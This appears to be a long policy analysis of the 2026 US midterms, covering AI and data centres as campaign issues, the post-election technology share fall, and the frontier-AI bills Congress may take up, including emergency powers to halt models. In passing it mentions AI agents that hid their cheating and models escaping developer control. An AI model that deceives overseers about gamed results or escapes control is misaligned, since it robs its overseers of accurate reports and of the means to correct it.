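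Democrats had not won so many House seats since 1992. In the Senate, they had 47 seats when the state-law moratorium failed in 2025. They took Republican seats in states including Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. Franzen notes that Kansas had last elected a Democratic senator in 1932. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate two years after crypto money helped to remove him.

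### Whether AI decided any of it

Democrats won 258 House seats, 40 more than the 218 needed for a majority. In the Senate they needed 51 seats, because Vance would break a tie for the Republicans, and they won five more than that. No published evidence comes close to showing that AI decided at least 41 House races and six Senate races, the minimum for it to have given Democrats both chambers.

Other explanations are much stronger. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News describes voters as angry about high prices and the war with Iran, which began in February, and concerned about corruption. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the economic issues that had helped Trump win in 2024 hurt his party in 2026. A president's party also usually loses House seats at the midterms. Democrats gained 40 in 2018, during Trump's first term, when hardly anyone was campaigning on AI.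 They started with more seats this time, so they had to win more difficult districts, but the war and rising prices can explain those wins without AI.

Several writers nevertheless say AI played a large part in the result. In *TIME*, Chow (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. Merchant (*A generative election*, 2026) names data centres, AI and "tech oligarchs" among the biggest losers. As early as August, Levy (*Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, 2026) reported that local opposition had changed the campaign and led Trump to defend the industry.

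They are right about the campaign and about the ballot measures, where voters were asked directly about data centres. But candidates can spend months arguing about an issue that changes few votes. On 30 October, Hashim and two colleagues at Transformer published "Was this the AI election?". Hashim's answer, which he repeated the morning after the vote, was no. He accepts that AI played some role, but thinks it decided votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, call it an "uncontroversial early verdict" that AI decided few votes, but add that the fight over data centres was fierce enough to change policy in many of the most contested places.

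The exit polls mostly support this view. More than half of voters told NBC that AI and data centres were at least a major factor in their choice. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were not the most important issue. In every closely fought Senate state, large majorities opposed having a data centre nearby. Nationally, most people who opposed having one nearby voted for Democrats.

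That last finding does not prove that the issue won votes, because it could easily arise even if the issue changed none. Suppose that 54 of 100 voters chose Democrats and 46 chose Republicans, all for reasons unrelated to AI or data centres. If 46 of the Democratic voters and 30 of the Republican voters opposed a local data centre, 61% of the 76 opponents would have voted Democratic.

The Republican vote is more informative, because most Republicans also opposed a data centre near their homes, according to CBS News, but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. For the typical Republican, then, the issue did not outweigh party loyalty.

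Data centres may still have decided a few very close races in the Democrats' favour, but nobody can say which ones. If 300,000 people vote in a district and the Democrat wins by 3,000, the race would have been tied had 1,500 of the Democrat's voters chosen the Republican instead. That is one voter in 200, far too few for an exit poll to detect.

AI is also hard to separate from other explanations for how people vote. An exit poll might record a voter who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill as angry about prices, and one who dislikes technology executives paying for access to Trump as angry about corruption. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes data centres as a "convenient proxy" for larger arguments about the country's future, including inequality and billionaires' closeness to political leaders.

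This makes the election a weaker mandate for regulating AI models than some winners may claim. Franzen similarly writes that the winners came from very different states and that there was "no single Democratic AI mandate". But the new majority can legislate on AI without a mandate, even though it was elected by voters who were thinking about petrol prices.

### The fall in technology shares

American shares rose on Wednesday 4 November, the day after the election, partly because investors were relieved that control of Congress was not in doubt. On Thursday shares dropped sharply. The Nasdaq, a stock index dominated by technology companies, fell more than 5%, and more than $2 trillion of market value disappeared, according to NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026). *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) puts the losses in technology shares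 over the days after the election at $2.5 trillion and suggests that investors were adjusting prices to the new Congress.

The election was probably the main trigger, but the delay leaves some doubt. Investors already knew on Wednesday that Democrats had won and that voters had rejected data centres almost everywhere. They may have needed a day to work out the consequences, as NPR's report explains the reversal. Or they may have been looking for a reason to sell. Technology shares had already had a rough year, as investors began to doubt that the enormous spending on AI would pay off soon.

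Even the part that came from the election was only partly about regulating AI models. David Busch, the chief investment officer of Trajan Wealth, told NPR that investors feared both more regulation of AI and resistance to building data centres. The second fear was more immediate, because new governors can restrict construction without Trump's approval, while he can veto a federal law on AI models. Limits on construction would also reduce chip sales and slow companies such as Meta and Alphabet, which need many more data centres for their AI plans.

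Tesla and SpaceX fell especially sharply. Musk controls both, and investors also feared that Democrats would investigate him after he had spent so much to defeat them. SpaceX develops AI models and plans a data centre in Texas, so all of these fears applied to it. Tesla mainly sells cars, so its fall is harder to attribute to rules for frontier models.

Share prices could have fallen this much even if investors thought harsh rules were unlikely. If they came to see a one-in-ten chance of restrictions that would halve the value of these companies, a 5% drop would be about right. A certain but modest rise in costs could produce the same drop. A single day's prices cannot show which of these investors expected, or how much of the $2 trillion fall came from regulation of models, limits on data centres or older doubts about AI profits.

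A lasting fall in AI share prices could create political pressure against regulation. Millions of Americans own shares in AI companies through pension funds and retirement accounts, so opponents of regulation could tell voters that strict rules would cost them part of their savings. This is a more personal argument than the race with China.

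## The bills before Congress and the president's veto

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 with several AI bills to choose from. The proposals for frontier models range from regular outside evaluation to a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most fields. Democrats could send Trump a bill with the votes of four Republican senators, but they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to override his veto. An AI law in the next two years will therefore probably need his consent.

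### The proposals compared

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It is shorter than their June draft, which it replaces. Anthropic circulated its own draft in the autumn. Josh Hawley has written two bills with Democrats, one on testing and one on liability. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want the ban.

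| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Hawley's two bills | Sanders–Casar ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Three Republicans and three Democrats | None; a company wrote it | Hawley, with Democrats Richard Blumenthal (testing) and Dick Durbin (liability) | Sanders (independent) and Casar (Democrat) |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ training operations; strictest duties only for the largest developers | Frontier models | Above 10²⁶ operations for testing; AI systems generally for liability | Superintelligence banned; other advanced AI paused |
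| Testing | Licensed outside evaluators | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | Energy Department | New federal department |
| Power to block a release | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A federal court, if Commerce asks | Release is illegal until the developer joins the testing programme | No release without the new department's approval |
| Liability | Developers stay under existing law; evaluators are mostly immune | Existing state law | Victims can sue over defective AI | Up to 20 years in prison; companies can be dissolved |
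| State laws | Overrides those on frontier disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides the same kinds, and stops states from suspending models | States can go further | No override in the sponsors' summary |

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places more duties on larger companies. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and taken in more than $50 million must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. They must regularly send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

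The top tier covers companies with at least $10 billion of AI spending and $5 billion of revenue over three years. They would have to hire an evaluator, licensed by the Commerce Department, to report at least every six months on whether their safeguards are adequate. That improves on the Joint Commitment, whose auditors need no licence and check only that a company's controls work as the company intended. The evaluators would also have a legal right of access to records, staff and systems.

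The bill's standard of adequacy is looser than it sounds, because a model meets it if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion of benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so an evaluator could approve the model. Many people would refuse that gamble, especially if the damage included deaths.

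Another weakness is that Commerce may raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If dangerous models could be built with less computing than that, officials would have to ask Congress to cover them.

Evaluators would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless victims could prove wilful misconduct. Small organisations might refuse the work without this protection, since one lawsuit could ruin them. But the immunity would make losing a licence the main penalty for careless work.

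The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill sets the same threshold for a catastrophe as California's SB 53, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Disobeying an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

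The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June lasted almost three weeks, which is within the time limit of a provisional order. Courts could have reviewed such an order only if Anthropic had claimed that it was unconstitutional. But Howard Lutnick would have had to describe the danger with "reasonable particularity", state what would end the order, and send Congress a copy within three days. He would also have needed reason to fear a catastrophe, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was far too minor to justify that fear.

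Under the bill, no one else in the executive branch, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could probably still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign spies.

The emergency power would apply at once, but the evaluations would take longer to begin. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, Commerce would have until late August to write its rules for evaluators. The largest companies would then have to hire an evaluator within a year of the first licence. If Commerce took until its deadline, the companies could wait until August 2028, less than five months before Trump leaves office.

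### Anthropic's weaker draft

Anthropic's representatives had been quietly pitching their draft bill to members of Congress before Politico obtained it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Politico published the text on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft's figures for deaths and damage match those in the FRONTIER Act.

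The biggest difference between the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft is who decides whether a company must stop. If an evaluator finds that a new model is about to escape, both texts give the evaluator up to 72 hours to alert the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act then lets the Secretary of Commerce order the company to stop that day, while Anthropic's draft requires government lawyers to convince a judge first.

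Critics cited in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) point out that, under Anthropic's draft bill, the judge would have to decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

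Critics also worried about the evaluators. Companies would choose and pay them, as under the FRONTIER Act, but the evaluators would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so if the rules proved too weak, Congress would have to pass another law. States could not make up for weak federal rules, because the draft would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

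Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. These provisions address some of the dangers the summer's incidents exposed. But he thinks the draft as a whole might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes at length. He described the draft as a translation of the company's published ideas into legal language, without everything it would like to see in law. On the main criticisms, he replied that:

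- Anthropic would rewrite the wording on preemption, and wants states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.
- The power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should guard it against abuse, though the bar must not be so high that the government never uses it.
- The figures for deaths and damage came from California law, and it is probably time to reconsider them.

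Cimino's concern about abuse is reasonable, since his company lost two models to an unexplained government letter. His comparison with workplace safety law is less convincing because, as Mowshowitz notes, that law lets a judge issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz argues that the government should be able to stop a dangerous AI model first and debate it afterwards. A sensible compromise would let Commerce act immediately but require it to persuade a judge within days. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review are too long, and Anthropic's draft has no quick way to stop a model.

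It is unclear whether the draft would have protected Anthropic from a repeat of what happened in June. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model, but Cimino wrote that it would not replace export controls, the power Lutnick used.

The draft, with its self-certified evaluators, also fell short of Anthropic's position in June, when the company called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted state rules to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's proposal.

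### Hawley's bills and the ban on superintelligence

Hawley and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Energy Department before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and hand over its code, training data and weights on request. A company that released a model without joining would be fined at least $1 million a day. Models would not have to pass the tests. The sponsors wanted the department to use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress.

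The same month, Hawley and Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. Someone harmed by one could sue the developer over a faulty design or a missing warning. The bill is close to what Hawley demanded at his September hearing on the Hugging Face breach, though it would be most useful for harms with an identifiable victim, such as a teenager hurt by a chatbot's advice. Durbin is retiring from the Senate, so Hawley will need a new Democratic partner.

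*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, goes much further. It would ban the development of superintelligence and halt work on other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

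The sponsors argue that they are holding companies to their own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Meta and OpenAI had each said they would stop development if they could not make a model safe, and that Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path.

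The bill's main weakness is its broad definitions. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Today's best models already do so in many kinds of programming, mathematics and office work, so a court might decide that some products on sale are illegal superintelligence. The bill also bans models that can deceive people, as OpenAI's agents did when they hid their cheating. Casar has said that he does not want to pause all AI, but a ban this broad could stop much more than its sponsors intend.

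The pause would bind only American developers until other countries agreed to one. Sanders urged Trump to seek limits with Xi Jinping during Xi's state visit in September. The day before the bill appeared, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants stronger safeguards, praised the sponsors but preferred a "more measured approach".

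### Why the Republican Congress passed none of them

Republican leaders controlled which bills reached a vote, and they had little reason to embarrass Trump. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies when Obernolte and Trahan published their June draft, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had taken the opposite approach to Hawley's bills by proposing a waiver programme that would exempt AI companies from existing federal rules.

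House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the moratorium on state AI laws in June 2025 by warning that regulation by 50 states would have implications for national security. This concern explains why he wanted to override state laws, but not why the House should leave frontier models without federal rules. The FRONTIER Act would have given him much of what he asked for. He could have brought it to the floor and let its Republican sponsors argue that companies need uniform standards, as Scott Peters, a California Democrat, did in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

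Preemption also divided the people who wanted regulation. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Mollenkamp reported that Trahan had already faced "significant pushback" over the draft's three-year ban on state laws about AI development. In July the sponsors narrowed the ban to laws on catastrophic risk but also dropped its time limit. Many Republicans would not support new federal rules without preemption.

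Congress had little time to consider the FRONTIER Act, because the House sent it to two committees just before the August recess and most members then spent the autumn campaigning. But Hawley introduced his bills almost a year earlier, so lack of time cannot be the main reason Congress has not acted. All these bills expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

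### The votes needed in 2027

Democrats hold 56 seats in the new Senate and at least 258 in the House, where an early projection gave them 261. The table uses the projected figure and assumes that all members vote and all Democrats vote in favour.

| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | 56 | 261 |
| Votes needed to get an ordinary bill through | 60 (cloture) | 218 |
| Republicans needed for that | 4 | 0 |
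| Votes needed to override a veto | 67 | 290 |
| Republicans needed for that | 11 | 29 |

Democrats would need 28 to 32 House Republicans to override a veto, depending on the four races still open. Absences can lower that number. If 15 Republicans stayed away, two-thirds of those voting would be 280, so Democrats with 261 seats would need only 19 Republicans. In the Senate, cloture needs 60 votes however many senators turn up.

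Democrats could abolish the 60-vote requirement with their own majority and then pass a bill without any Republican votes. Trump could still veto it, so the change would gain them little on AI while he is president.

Democrats are also unlikely to vote together. Peters, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Politico that the discussion of AI so far was "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact" (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). If five Democratic senators and 20 Democratic representatives opposed a bill as strict as the Sanders–Casar ban, its supporters would need 16 Republican senators and 49 Republican representatives to override a veto.

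Few Republicans have yet backed binding rules for frontier models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists Erin Houchin of Indiana and Scott Franklin of Florida as Obernolte's Republican co-sponsors in the House. Even if all three return in January, they are about a tenth of the Republicans needed to override a veto. The bill they supported also overrides state laws, and they might reject one that does not.

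In the Senate, Hawley is the clearest supporter. Katie Britt of Alabama may be open to narrower rules, since she joined him and Blumenthal in proposing to ban AI companions for children. Susan Collins, who helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, can't help because Democrats took her seat. It looks possible to find three more Republicans for cloture, but not ten more to override a veto, unless AI causes a disaster or Trump becomes much less popular within his party.

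Export controls aimed at China may be the AI issue on which Congress could most easily defy Trump. A House committee has already backed limits on chip exports over the objections of his AI adviser.

### What Trump might sign

Forecasters disagree about how strong an AI bill Trump would sign. After the election, Hashim predicted a strong bill that Trump may sign. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that any bill will have to survive the veto of an administration that prefers light regulation, and that this creates an opening for a modest law. His forecast is partly advice, since he works at the Cato Institute, which also wants light regulation.

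Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that the chance of a law was "much higher than people anticipate", because a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Smith and her co-authors think the election could bring a federal standard, but they do not expect it to end the differences between state laws.

Trump has given little sign of changing his position since the election. On 6 November he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI but offered no details, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). His officials have kept to voluntary measures, such as the deadlines they set in December for the Joint Commitment. He might still sign a bill, since the Joint Commitment allows for its steps to be made law.

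The most plausible bargain would combine outside evaluation with preemption of state AI laws. The election made preemption more valuable to Trump because Democrats also won governorships, attorney general posts and state legislative chambers, which makes more state AI laws likely. But Democrats now have less reason to give up those laws for little in return. Bracy notes that Manny Rutinel, a main author of Colorado's original AI law, has won a House seat.

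A revised FRONTIER Act is a natural starting point because both sides would get something they want. Trahan's office told Reuters that she plans to pursue legislation on independent evaluation and on companies' responsibility for harm caused by their AI. The evaluation duties alone would be a large departure from the light-touch policy, even if they covered only a handful of companies. If 2027 passes without a serious incident, Londono's forecast is more likely to be right than Hashim's. But if another breach did serious damage, Trump might prefer to sign a strong bill than be blamed for blocking it, as Hashim's forecast suggests.

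Trump can also let a bill become law without endorsing it, by neither signing nor vetoing it for ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress stays in session.

### What Democrats can do without his signature

Congress can investigate without Trump's consent. Democratic committee chairs will decide which hearings to hold and can issue subpoenas, which legally require people to testify or hand over documents. Sam Altman could decline Hawley's invitation in September because it was not a subpoena. Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. In October, Zoe Lofgren of California and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report any unintended actions by their AI tools, and from January their committees can require the companies to answer.

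WilmerHale expects Democrats to question the administration as well, especially about the Commerce Department's approval of chip sales to China and the effect of staff cuts on the government's cyber-defence agency. They may also ask about AI companies' donations to Trump's White House ballroom. A subpoena for the secret framework for reviewing models would be among the most useful.

Subpoenas are slow to enforce. Congress can refer someone who defies one for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges. Biden's Justice Department prosecuted Steve Bannon for defying a House committee, and he went to prison in 2024. Trump's Justice Department would be unlikely to prosecute his own officials. Private companies are easier to pursue, because the Senate can ask a court to order them to comply. Few of them also want a public fight with the lawmakers who write their rules.

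Spending bills need Trump's signature, but he also needs Congress to pass them, because much of the government shuts down without money. Democrats could add a clause that forbids the Justice Department to spend money on suing states over their AI laws, or one that gives CAISI more money to test models. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to LawAI. Such clauses would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto the whole bill if he was willing to risk a shutdown.

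Mills suggests adding AI rules to a bill that Congress passes every year. The obvious choice is the defence bill, which Republicans tried to use for the state-law moratorium in 2025. It is also the only bill on which Congress overrode Trump in his first term. He vetoed it in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects online platforms from lawsuits, and large majorities of both parties voted to override him. Republicans who would not override him on AI alone might do so to protect military pay.

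**Nominations.** Senior officials need the approval of a simple majority of senators, so 56 Democrats can reject any nominee. They could, for example, refuse to confirm a new FTC commissioner without a promise to enforce companies' safety commitments. This works only when a post falls vacant, and Trump can often fill a vacancy temporarily with an acting official. Senators would also have no say over who runs the FRONTIER Act's new system, because the bill lets the Commerce Secretary appoint the under secretary for AI security without a Senate vote. Democrats could amend the bill to require a vote before they pass it.
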